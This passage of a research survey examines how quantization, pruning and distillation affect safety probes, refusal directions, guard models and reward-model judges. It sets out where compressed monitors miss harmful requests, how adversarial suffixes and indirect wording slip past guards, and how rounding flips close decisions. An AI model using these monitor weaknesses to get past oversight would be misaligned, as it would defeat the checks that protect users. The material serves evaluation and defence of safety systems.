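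Compression rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 30° to 35°. On XSTest, however, the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010, from starting values between 0.878 and 0.931. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.042. The old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that new probes could achieve, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the rotation alone. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

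The rotation was not specific to the safety direction either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction did.

False alarms rose even though the AUC stayed stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distilled models. A shift in scores has this effect, as in the second row of the table of invented examples, and resetting the threshold would remove that part of the problem. The high rate in the base models is a separate weakness. The probes respond partly to alarming words, and on OR-Bench one of them barely outperformed a classifier that used only the text of the prompt (AUC 0.669 against 0.640).

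These results don't show what happens when distillation makes a model smaller, because each distilled model had the same size as its base. A smaller student usually has fewer activations per layer, so an ordinary probe trained on the teacher cannot run on it. Anchored probes avoid this problem because the number of anchors sets the number of inputs. Bakker and Louizos tested them on a general knowledge task, and a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion weights worked well on one with 70 billion. A probe trained on the larger model performed near chance on the smaller one, and distillation usually goes in that direction. Even a probe trained on the smaller model reached an AUC of only 0.682 there, so that model probably held less of the relevant information.

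### Danger recognition at 8 and 4 bits

*Silent Alarm* (July 2026) tested whether quantized models still recognise dangerous prompts before they start to reply. It used the Jacobian lens rather than a fixed probe. At each layer, this method estimates which words the model's activations make it likely to produce later. *Silent Alarm* counted how many of the top 100 words came from a fixed list of 170 about refusal, risk and illegality. It then computed how well this count separated 313 dangerous prompts from 320 harmless ones with alarming wording.

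The researchers re-estimated the lens for every build, so the results are closer to those of a retrained probe. They show whether the information remains, but a fixed monitor could still miss it.

At 8 bits, AUC changed by at most 0.011 in any of the six models. At 4 bits, it changed by at most 0.006 in the four models whose original AUCs were between 0.973 and 0.979, but fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. Together with the weak layer in Qwen2.5 3B, this suggests that smaller models may be more vulnerable, though two examples are too few to establish it.

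The sixth model was a copy of Qwen3 4B edited to remove refusal. Its AUC rose from 0.593 to 0.679 at 4 bits, and *Silent Alarm* suggests that rounding partly erased the edit. That would fit the late-changes hypothesis, with compression in this case improving safety. But the behavioural evidence is weak, since harmful replies fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of nine prompts, and the model still refused nothing.

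*Silent Alarm* also concludes that the main vulnerability of quantized models is greater compliance with dangerous requests. In three ordinary Qwen models, words about complying became relatively more common on dangerous prompts at 4 bits. But these word counts did not predict the models' behavior, because the share of harmful replies did not rise in any of them. It went from 20.4% to 18.8% in one model, stayed at 4.8% in another, and went from 6.7% to 5.4% in the third.

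*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports a similar result for recognition in a smaller test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation between 16 harmful prompts and 16 similar harmless ones was 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits and 5.42 at 4 bits.

### The refusal direction

Changing a model's activations along the refusal direction can start or stop refusal, whereas a probe's direction may only correlate with harm. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless prompts from the average on 128 harmful ones, at each layer and several token positions. They then picked whichever of the resulting directions controlled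 refusal best.

Every tested build still had such a direction. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows how closely each build's direction matched the original's. The last column gives the share of 100 harmful requests that succeeded when followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to defeat refusal.

| Build | Cosine similarity | Same layer and token position | Attacks that succeeded, original → build |
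|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 8 bits | 0.996 | Yes | Not tested |
| Llama 2, AWQ | 0.996 | Yes | Not tested |
| Llama 2, Wanda, ordinary calibration text | 0.539 | No | 9% → 24% |
| Llama 2, Wanda, refusals as calibration text | 0.351 | No | 9% → 13% |
| Llama 2, magnitude pruning | 0.337 | No | 9% → 35% |
| Llama 3, 8 bits | 0.990 | Yes | Not tested |
| Llama 3, AWQ | 0.994 | Yes | Not tested |
| Llama 3, Wanda, ordinary calibration text | 0.902 | Yes | 1% → 13% |
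| Llama 3, Wanda, refusals as calibration text | 0.732 | No | 1% → 4% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning changes the refusal direction drastically and that this explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. The drastic change is doubtful. In four of the five pruned builds, the selected direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model, and directions from two places can differ even within one unchanged model. In the only pruned build where the place was the same, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.902. The place may also have changed for a trivial reason, since a small disturbance can change which of several nearly equal candidates is selected.

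The Wanda results contradict the explanation that compressed models lose safety because their refusal direction changes. For both models, the build whose direction was less similar to the original model's resisted attacks better. The calibration text probably mattered more, because examples of refusal help the pruning method identify the weights that refusal depends on. Chhabra and Khalili also did not measure attacks on the quantized builds, so their study can't link a preserved direction to preserved refusal.

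Other work shows only a loose link between the direction and the model's behaviour. In Kadadekar's audit, the direction's similarity stayed above 0.97 even in builds that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. Movement along the direction also did not predict the behavioural shifts that Kaya reported.

Cosine similarity compares the orientation of the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before and after compression. But refusal depends on how far a particular prompt lies along the refusal direction, and on how later layers use that value. Suppose that harmful prompts average 5 along this direction, harmless ones average 1, and the model refuses above 3. If compression lowers every value by 1, the averages become 4 and 0. Their difference is unchanged, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1, but a harmful request that was at 3.5 is now at 2.5, and the model answers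 it.

Averaging also hides noise. If compression adds independent errors to the activations for each prompt, averaging over 128 prompts shrinks the error by a factor of about eleven. The measured direction then barely changes, even though individual requests near the threshold still cross it.

A model can stop refusing with almost no visible change in its middle layers. Messenger examined DarkIdol, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B advertised as uncensored. DarkIdol separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the original (5.45 standard deviations against 5.67) and kept its refusal direction, yet it complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests. DarkIdol was not compressed, but it shows that an intact refusal direction doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. It also suggests that a probe used for monitoring may still flag requests that the model has stopped refusing.

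### Low false-alarm rates, rare hazards and pruned models

None of these studies reports recall at a 1% false positive rate separately for quantized models, and none tests a fixed probe on a rare category of harm or on a pruned model. The good results for quantization therefore don't cover the conditions in which a monitor is most likely to fail.

False alarms are a central constraint in practice. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. They also tested a setup that uses little compute, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and about 8% of requests go to a language model. If compression shifted the probe's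 scores, that share could change even if AUC did not.

Duan measured recall at 1% false positives but reported it by monitoring task, pooling quantization with fine-tuning. For harmful requests, the median loss was 10 points of recall, while AUC fell by only 0.024. Two thirds of those results come from fine-tuned models, so the median recall loss could be this large even if quantization did no harm.

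The missing number can be estimated if harmful and harmless scores follow normal curves with equal spread. In that case

recall at 1% false positives = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.326).

The harmful-request probes had a median AUC of 0.946 before any update, which corresponds to a recall of 48% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Lowering AUC by 0.024 reduces recall to 37%, a drop close to the 10 points that Duan observed. Quantization's median AUC losses of 0.002 to 0.006 would lower recall by about 1 to 3 points, a small loss for a typical build, assuming the developer resets the threshold. Measuring this loss directly would require a larger test set, because Duan's had only about 150 harmless prompts for this task, so the 1% limit allowed only one false alarm.

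Compression could damage a probe's detection of rare hazards far more without changing these averages much. Suppose that one hazard makes up 2% of the harmful test prompts and compression reduces the probe's AUC on it from 0.95 to 0.5, which is chance. Overall AUC would fall by just 0.009. The same loss would produce the 0.05 drop that Duan counted as large only if the hazard made up 11% of the harmful prompts. Duan found with sparse autoencoders that 4-bit rounding damages faint internal features first, which gives some reason to expect such losses. A probe for a broad category such as "harmful" can draw on many features, but detecting an obscure toxin may depend on a few faint ones.

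Long inputs are another gap in the evidence. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues developed score every token and keep the highest score, so that one dangerous passage in a long document can raise an alarm. Keeping the highest score also makes these probes more sensitive to noise. If compression adds an independent error with standard deviation 0.1 to the score of each of 1,000 tokens, the average score moves by about 0.003, but the highest can rise by about 0.3, which would produce more false alarms on long harmless documents. Duan's main results come from the last token of the prompt and do not test this effect. In a small check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's reply lost 0.082 AUC after an update, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

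The evidence for pruned models is only indirect. In the one pruned build with a like-for-like comparison, the refusal direction rotated to a cosine of 0.902. If a probe's direction rotated as much, an AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.93 and, by the same formula, recall at 1% false positives would fall from 50% to 41%. These estimates leave out any noise or shift in the scores that pruning adds. Elluru and colleagues found that pruning rotates and weakens many features in vision-language models, which also suggests that a fixed probe would lose more accuracy after pruning than after quantization.

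## Guard models and judges that are themselves compressed

Unlike a probe, a guard model is large enough to be worth compressing, especially for developers who want to check every request on a phone or a busy server.

### A guard small enough for a phone

In 2024 Meta released a heavily compressed guard, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. It takes up about 440 MB, roughly a seventh of the size of Llama Guard 3 1B, and generates at least 30 tokens per second on the processor of an ordinary Android phone, as Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, report. Meta combined four changes:

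- It removed whole layers and narrowed others.
- It cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to 20.
- It stored the weights in 4 bits.
- It trained the smaller model to imitate a larger guard.

Trimming a guard's output layer saves a lot of memory without reducing accuracy. A guard only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the code of a hazard category, so it never uses most of its vocabulary. With 2,048 activations per token, an output layer for 128,000 tokens has about 262 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up more than 0.5 GB, which is more than the whole finished guard. Removing the unused outputs doesn't change the ranking of the remaining 20.

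The other three changes could all affect verdicts, yet the small guard had both a lower false-positive rate and a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 1B in English and in five of eight other languages. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The improvement probably comes from the larger teacher, since pruning and rounding alone seldom improve a classifier. In the remaining three languages, the small guard did not beat Llama Guard 3 1B on both measures, so developers serving speakers of those languages can't rely on the English result. Independent tests of this build are hard to find.

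### Rounding a finished guard

Many developers round the weights of an existing guard without retraining it. Red Hat AI, which publishes compressed copies of popular models, did this with Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights, and tested the result on a large collection of safety datasets. With 4-bit weights, average recall fell from 57.1% to 56.3% and average F1 from 0.671 to 0.665. With 8-bit weights and activations, average recall was 56.8%.

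On XSTest, the 4-bit build caught 153 of the 200 unsafe prompts, three fewer than the original. Its F1 suggests that false alarms also fell by three, from 18 to 15. The build was slightly less likely to flag prompts, safe or unsafe, so lowering its threshold might recover the three extra misses.

Small average losses can still hide larger ones on particular hazards. *SafeVision* (2025) reports the accuracy of a guard model that classifies images, with and without a 4-bit key-value cache.

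| Test set | Original cache | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (many hazards) | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| UnsafeBench (many hazards) | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Cigarettes | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| Violence | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| Self-hanging | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| Gunmen | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Sexual and other adult content | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Weapons | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points on the six single-hazard sets and by 1.0 point on the four broad ones, two of which the table leaves out. Some of the single-hazard sets may be small. The rise on weapons, for instance, could come from one image in a set of about 90. But accuracy fell on the other five, and compression shortened the running time by only 2.6%.

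Other direct tests are too small to be conclusive. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, gave 100 attack prompts to Llama Guard 3 8B and to its 8-bit build. The original detected 33 and the build 28. They conclude that quantization appears to be a poor strategy for security. Even if the build missed five prompts that the original detected and detected no new ones, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. They also list 4.89 GB of memory for the original, but 8 billion weights at 16 bits need about 16 GB, so the baseline may not have been what they intended.

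Similarly, the publisher of *Qwen3Guard Stream 4B bnb fp4*, a community build of another guard, recommends FP4 over NF4 because NF4 builds downgraded one of 24 test items, a Turkish jailbreak, from "unsafe" to "controversial". Three NF4 configurations made this error, but they are not independent tests because they all round the weights to the same sixteen levels.

### Small guards trained by larger ones

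Distillation can shrink a guard far more than rounding can. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts with seven hazard categories and trained much smaller models on those labels. They tested the teacher and the students on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from other sources. The table shows two of the students. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

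| | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | DistilBERT, 66 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, main test | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | 0.588 | 0.568 | 0.618 |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 73.6% | 70.8% | 77.1% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.3% |
| F1 on self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| F1 on harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |

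The students come close to a teacher at least 16 times their size. The 0.5B student blocked 23 of 600 harmless prompts and the teacher blocked 29, so the student's advantage on false alarms is uncertain. Llama Guard 3 1B did clearly worse than the student, blocking 11.5%. A classifier that only counts words and letter sequences scored 0.529 on the main test, higher than any of the neural students, but it blocked 25.2% of the harmless prompts. The main test contains only harmful prompts, so reacting to alarming words hardly lowers a model's score.

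The students are weak in sparse categories for two reasons. Self-harm had only about 1,300 training examples, the fewest of any hazard, and the 0.5B student fell furthest behind its teacher in that category. Cruz Filho and colleagues compensated for rarity by weighting each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, which gave self-harm a weight of about 8. When they removed this weighting from a small test model, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of harmful prompts it blocked fell from 49% to 26%. Distillation can therefore lose a rare hazard because of how errors are weighted in training, and developers can prevent much of that loss.

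The student does badly on harmful advice for a different reason. The teacher does badly on it too, and Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition. It overlaps with both ordinary advice and instructions for crime, and a larger student wouldn't fix that overlap.

Other small guards also do well on average. *HarmAug* (2024) used a language model to write extra harmful instructions as training data, and a distilled guard with 435 million weights then matched the F1 of guards with more than 7 billion. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.9 over seven sets of prompts for a guard with 0.8 billion weights, against 92.1 for one with 4 billion. Replies were harder to judge than prompts at the same size, with an F1 of 71.9 against 95.9 on WildGuard's test data. Testing on prompts alone can therefore overstate the performance of a guard that also has to check replies.

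### Do small guards fail on the difficult prompts?

Two guards with similar average scores can make different mistakes. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama Guard 3 1B with the 8B version on WildGuardMix, a set of prompts and replies. The small guard was wrong and the large one was right on 5.09% of the items. For example, the small guard flagged a harmless question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*.

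The small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A hypothetical system that used the large guard on exactly those 5.09% of items, and the small guard on the rest, would have scored 0.810. It would beat the large guard because the small guard also gets some items right that the large one gets wrong. The two guards therefore disagree in both directions more than the modest difference in F1 suggests. Similarly, a quantized model can match the original's accuracy while getting different items right.

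Lee and colleagues then tried to predict which items needed the large guard. One rule used the small guard's own uncertainty, sending an item to the large guard whenever the small one gave a probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. They also trained a small network, called a router, to pick out the difficult items from the small guard's final-layer activations. On a scale where 1 means picking exactly the right items, the uncertainty rule averaged 0.35 over six test sets and the router averaged 0.50, though the uncertainty rule did better on one of the six. The small guard evidently makes many of its mistakes with high confidence, and even the router misidentified many items.

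### Tracing a bad build to one layer

Cruz Filho and colleagues also quantized their 0.5B student to 8 bits, and its macro-F1 on the main test fell from 0.503 to 0.467. They attribute the drop to borderline decisions, but it is large for 8-bit weights. The quantized copy ran in llama.cpp and the original ran in other software, so the change of software could explain part of the drop.

*Sirius-Tiamat* found the cause of a similar failure. Its model, Laya, works much like a guard, though it isn't one. It reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability without writing a reply. Rounding only the weights to 8 bits, with one step size per output channel, changed 7 of 1,494 decisions. Another common 8-bit method, which also rounds the activations as the model runs, changed 450 decisions and lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 67.5%.

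Nearly all of that damage came from one type of layer, the second half of each feed-forward block. When the researchers left those layers at full precision, the number of changed decisions dropped from 450 to 44. They suspect that a few very large activations enter these layers and make the rounding too coarse for the other activations, just as outlying weights can, but they did not inspect the activations. At least nine 8-bit copies of Laya were already available for download, and no one had published a test of whether compression changed their decisions.

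Removing the top six of Laya's 28 layers caused a different problem. It changed only 11 of the 1,494 decisions but raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 5.9% to 39.2%. Accuracy was still 87%, so the model had become far too unsure of correct answers.

A guard with this fault could rank every verdict correctly and still stop flagging harmful requests. Suppose it flags requests when the probability of harm is above 0.9, and pruning lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.60 for a typical harmful request. The guard still considers "harmful" the likelier verdict, but it no longer flags the request. Temperature scaling can repair this by dividing all the scores by one fitted number before they are converted to probabilities. In this example, dividing by 0.14 turns 0.60 back into 0.95. Laya's calibration error fell to 3.6% with a temperature fitted without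 labelled data.

*Sirius-Tiamat* also tested whether a short distillation could undo the effects of heavier pruning. With 12 layers removed, 44% of decisions changed on the kinds of question Laya was trained on. Two passes of training on the original model's answers reduced that to 9%, but on unfamiliar public benchmark questions the share fell only from 62% to 45%. Laya was close to guessing on those questions even before compression, so many of the decisions were easy to change. Still, a distilled guard may recover well on the hazards in its training data and remain unreliable on others, and a test drawn from the training categories would not reveal that unreliability.

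### Reward models and judges

Developers use reward models and language-model judges to choose among replies, filter training data and grade safety tests, so errors in a compressed judge can spread to other models. *The Vulnerability Window* measured how often 4-bit quantization changes such choices. Its main test, RewardBench, pairs a better reply with a worse one, and the model is correct if it scores the better one higher. The table shows results for six reward models under two quantization methods, NF4 and plain rounding to the nearest level.

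| Reward model | NF4: decisions changed | NF4: accuracy, in points | Plain rounding: decisions changed | Plain rounding: accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6.8% | −2.1 | 12.3% | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.0% | −0.03 | 7.0% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.6% | −1.0 | 6.2% | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | −0.9 | 3.0% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.2% | −0.4 | 2.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.2% | −0.2 | 1.6% | −0.7 |

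Across four methods, quantization changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions. Accuracy was most misleading for the NF4 build of the Llama 1B model, where 119 of 2,985 decisions changed but accuracy barely moved because 60 got worse and 59 got better. Such close cancellation is unusual. In the smallest model, accuracy fell by 2 to 5.5 points depending on the method, which an ordinary benchmark would have shown.

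Compression affects small models most because more of their decisions are close relative to the rounding noise. Under NF4, 24.9% of the 0.6B model's decisions had margins smaller than two standard deviations of the noise, compared with 7.0% for the 8B model. A more accurate rounding method doesn't always help. GPTQ reproduced the Llama 1B model's layer outputs about three times as accurately as plain rounding did, yet it changed more decisions (9.2% against 7.0%). Smaller errors can still occur where decisions are close.

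### Where the flip formula stops working

The earlier formula for the chance that a decision changes, Φ(−|m|/σ), describes reward models fairly well. It overstated the total number of changes in all 30 combinations of model and method, typically by 20 to 45%, so a developer could use it as a cautious estimate.

The formula can underestimate how often rounding changes the decisions of judges that write their verdict as text. For a Qwen2.5 3B judge compressed with plain rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Some judges reversed decisions with margins of three to five standard deviations, where the formula gives a chance of about 0.1% or less. Safety guards such as Llama Guard also write their verdict as text, so they may behave more like these judges than like reward models, and rounding may change even their confident verdicts.

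Direct measurement works better than the formula when suitable test items are available. Counting changed decisions on 200 RewardBench items predicted the rate of changes on the remaining items to within about one point on average, while the formula was off by 2.35 points. The formula did better when the researchers applied the noise level from one dataset to another, with errors of 0.6 to 1.1 points against 3.4 for a simple count. Margins could therefore help when a developer has many requests involving a hazard but few labels.

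### When changed decisions become harmful ones

Changes in a reward model's decisions may do little damage in ordinary use. *The Vulnerability Window* had both the original and the NF4 build of the Llama 1B reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. They picked different solutions to half the problems, but the final answer differed in only 4.5%.

The changes did more harm when the candidates were adversarial. Each reward model scored one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. Plain rounding raised the share of problems on which the 0.6B model chose a wrong solution from 5.9% to 10.5%. Across the four smaller models in that family, rounding produced 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones.

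NF4 was not consistently harmful or helpful. It produced 73 harmful and 35 helpful changes in that family, but 13 harmful and 41 helpful ones in a second family of reward models. Two 7B judges also moved in opposite directions under NF4. As with refusal in Kaya's experiment, the direction of the change depended on the model as well as the method.

Harmful changes often outnumber helpful ones because an accurate judge starts with more correct decisions than wrong ones. Among the 0.6B model's close decisions, plain rounding reversed 16.1% of the correct ones and 30.7% of the wrong ones. But 82% of those decisions were correct before rounding, so rounding reversed 332 correct decisions and fixed 137 wrong ones.

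These experiments used math problems because a program can check the answers. They do not show how often a compressed reward model would prefer a dangerous reply, but an attacker who can submit many versions of a request is also searching for cases near the threshold.

### Re-scoring close decisions

If rounding mostly changes close decisions, a system could let the compressed model score everything and send only the close cases to a full-precision model. *The Vulnerability Window* tried this with 32 candidate solutions per problem. The quantized 0.6B model scored all of them, and a second model then re-scored the top-scoring candidate and any others close behind it. This second step covered about a quarter of the comparisons.

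| Scoring method | Accuracy of chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| Quantized 0.6B model alone | 80.03% |
| Close cases re-scored by the 16-bit 0.6B model | 80.82% |
| 16-bit 0.6B model alone | 81.02% |
| Close cases re-scored by a 16-bit 8B model | 81.49% |
| 16-bit 8B model alone | 81.77% |

Re-scoring with the same model at 16 bits recovered 80% of the loss from quantization. Re-scoring with the 8B model recovered 84% of the larger gap and cut the estimated scoring compute by about half. The noise formula did not contribute to these gains, since re-scoring a fixed number of top candidates per problem gave 0.35 points higher accuracy with the same compute.

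A compressed guard has no list of candidates to rank, but it could send requests that score near its threshold to the original guard. This suits quantized guards better than distilled ones. A quantized guard is a slightly altered copy of the original, so most of its new errors should be on requests near the threshold, whereas Lee and colleagues found that a smaller guard's uncertainty poorly predicts its mistakes. Re-scoring also requires keeping the original guard running, which gives up the memory saving unless it runs on another machine. It also can't catch a harmful request that the compressed guard confidently labels safe, and some of the quantized judges' errors suggest this might happen.

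### Five more misses in a million requests

Accuracy is a particularly poor check on a guard because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the guard raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, and compression lowers its recall from 90% to 85%. The guard then misses 15 harmful requests instead of 10, but its accuracy falls by only 0.0005 percentage points.

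| | Original guard | Compressed guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 85 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Accuracy | 98.9991% | 98.9986% |

Misses rise by half, but accuracy falls by only 0.0005 percentage points. If compression also lowered the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.99%, there would be 100 fewer false alarms, and accuracy would rise despite the extra misses.

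Testing on ordinary traffic would not find the loss either. Suppose that, for every 100 harmful requests, the compressed guard misses seven that the original caught and catches two that the original missed. A paired test needs about 280 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this loss, and finding that many in ordinary traffic would take about 2.8 million requests. Developers therefore need a separate collection of harmful requests.

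### When the guard and the chat model fail together

A miss by the guard leads to a harmful answer only if the chat model also answers the request. In the example above, suppose the chat model would answer 20 of the 100 harmful requests. Compression then causes between zero and five additional harmful answers, depending on how many of the five new misses are among those 20.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors tend to miss the harmful requests that the model answers. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways (blunt, direct and indirect) without changing what it asked for. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. Seven monitors checked the same requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows results for six of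 the monitors on the indirect versions.

| Monitor | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |
| Linear activation probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention-based activation probe | 71% | 22% |

Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the indirect requests. If its misses had been unrelated to Gemma's, it would have missed about 204 of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, but it missed about 252. The probes' misses overlapped with Gemma's even more, presumably because the probes read the same activations that Gemma uses. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged the indirect requests that Gemma answered at nearly the same rate as those it didn't, but the two rates were not close for direct requests.

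The common cause seems to be that both models and monitors use blunt wording as a sign of harm. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text, the share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a second monitor helped little. With false alarms held at 1%, no pair in which either monitor could raise the alarm beat the best single monitor. Training a guard on all three wordings, along with matching harmless requests, worked better, raising its recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

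Karne did not compare compressed with uncompressed versions, but the result suggests a risk in compressing both the chat model and its guard. Indirect requests are probably close decisions for both, so rounding could flip both decisions on the same request even if their rounding errors are unrelated. Suppose the chat model originally refuses every harmful request and the guard flags every one. As in the earlier example, both have margins of 0.5 standard deviations of noise on the same half of the requests and 3 on the other half. Compression then changes 15.5% of each system's decisions. Both fail on 4.8% of requests, nearly all of them in the close half, which is twice the 2.4% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

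Separate tests of the two compressed models would miss this overlap. A developer would have to pair the original and compressed versions of the chat model with each version of the guard, run the same harmful requests through all four pairs, and count the harmful answers that the guard fails to stop. Comparing the four counts would also show which compression caused any increase.

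## Protecting or exempting safety components

If a compressed model refuses less often than the original, its developer can compress the original differently, train the compressed model further, or leave the part that failed uncompressed. Experiments with these remedies also provide evidence about the damage. For example, the share of weights that must stay uncompressed to restore refusal indicates whether the loss was local or spread across the model.

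The clearest test so far of which layers need protection concerns the key-value cache. Xu and colleagues compressed the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, kept the other layers at 16, and counted lost refusals. The most sensitive layer was the first in Qwen, the fourth in Llama 3.1 and the thirty-second in Yi. Mixtral 8x7B has no small set of layers to protect, because compressing any one of 19 of its 32 layers eliminated more than 10% of refusals, and no single layer eliminated more than 21.9%. A developer could therefore protect some models by exempting only a few layers from compression, but a list of sensitive layers from one model would be of little use for another.

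### Keeping the important weights exact

Al Hakim and colleagues looked for important weights instead of layers. Their method, Critical Weight Protection, starts by measuring how sensitive a loss is to each weight, using the squared gradient averaged over 128 examples. It then gives each weight θ a safety score,

score(θ) = I_safety(θ) − β · I_general(θ),

where I_safety is the sensitivity on harmful requests from AdvBench, I_general is the sensitivity on ordinary instructions, and β is 1. The subtraction removes weights that matter for everything. A weight with sensitivities of 5 and 1 scores 4, while one with sensitivities of 9 and 8 scores only 1. The method computes a similar score for bias, adds the two, and keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits. AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

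The evaluation used three chat models and MultiJail, which has the same 315 harmful requests in several languages. The table shows the share of replies that a language model classified as safe, averaged over three runs.

| | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
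| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The protected builds did better than plain AWQ in eight of the nine rows. They also did better than the original models in eight rows, by more than 50 points for Llama in Korean and Arabic. Those gains are hard to explain, because keeping weights exact can prevent rounding damage but shouldn't make a model much safer than it was before rounding.

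Llama's Korean results were unstable even before compression. The judge classed 58.1% of the original model's Korean replies as invalid, meaning nonsensical or irrelevant. That share had a standard deviation of 13.2 points over the three runs, although random sampling of replies to 315 prompts should give less than 3. AWQ raised the invalid share to 67.6% and lowered the unsafe share from 26.3% to 22.4%. Llama's Korean "safety loss" under AWQ was therefore a loss of usable replies, and the protected build may have improved mainly because more of its replies were intelligible. Gemma's Korean safety loss was more genuine, because its unsafe share rose by 4.1 points.

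A control experiment by Al Hakim and colleagues adds to the doubt. They reversed the bias score, so that the method protected the weights that matter most for general ability and least for bias. This build did worse on bias than plain AWQ, which is surprising because a build that keeps 60% of its weights exact should be closer to the original than one that keeps none, whichever 60% it keeps. Perhaps the exact weights did not combine properly with AWQ's rescaling. Protecting randomly chosen weights would help separate the effect of the score from side effects of the procedure, but the comparisons did not include such a build.

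They also varied the share of protected weights in Llama. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts in English, attacks succeeded 7.3% of the time with 60% of the weights protected and 6.7% with 20%. The rate was 9.7% for the original model and 9.0% for plain AWQ, so there was no safety loss to restore. The experiment therefore can't show which weights a loss would come from, or whether protecting 20% of them would be enough to prevent it.

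The method also uses a lot of memory. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, before scales and other overhead. A model with 8 billion weights would take 11.2 GB, compared with about 8 GB if the whole model were stored at 8 bits. A mixed build is larger than a uniform 8-bit one whenever more than a third of its weights stay at 16 bits and the rest are at 4. In the same study, neither of the two main 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), changed any model's MultiJail score by more than 3.6 points. A developer with room for 11 bits per weight would probably do better using 8 bits throughout and keeping the remaining memory for something else.

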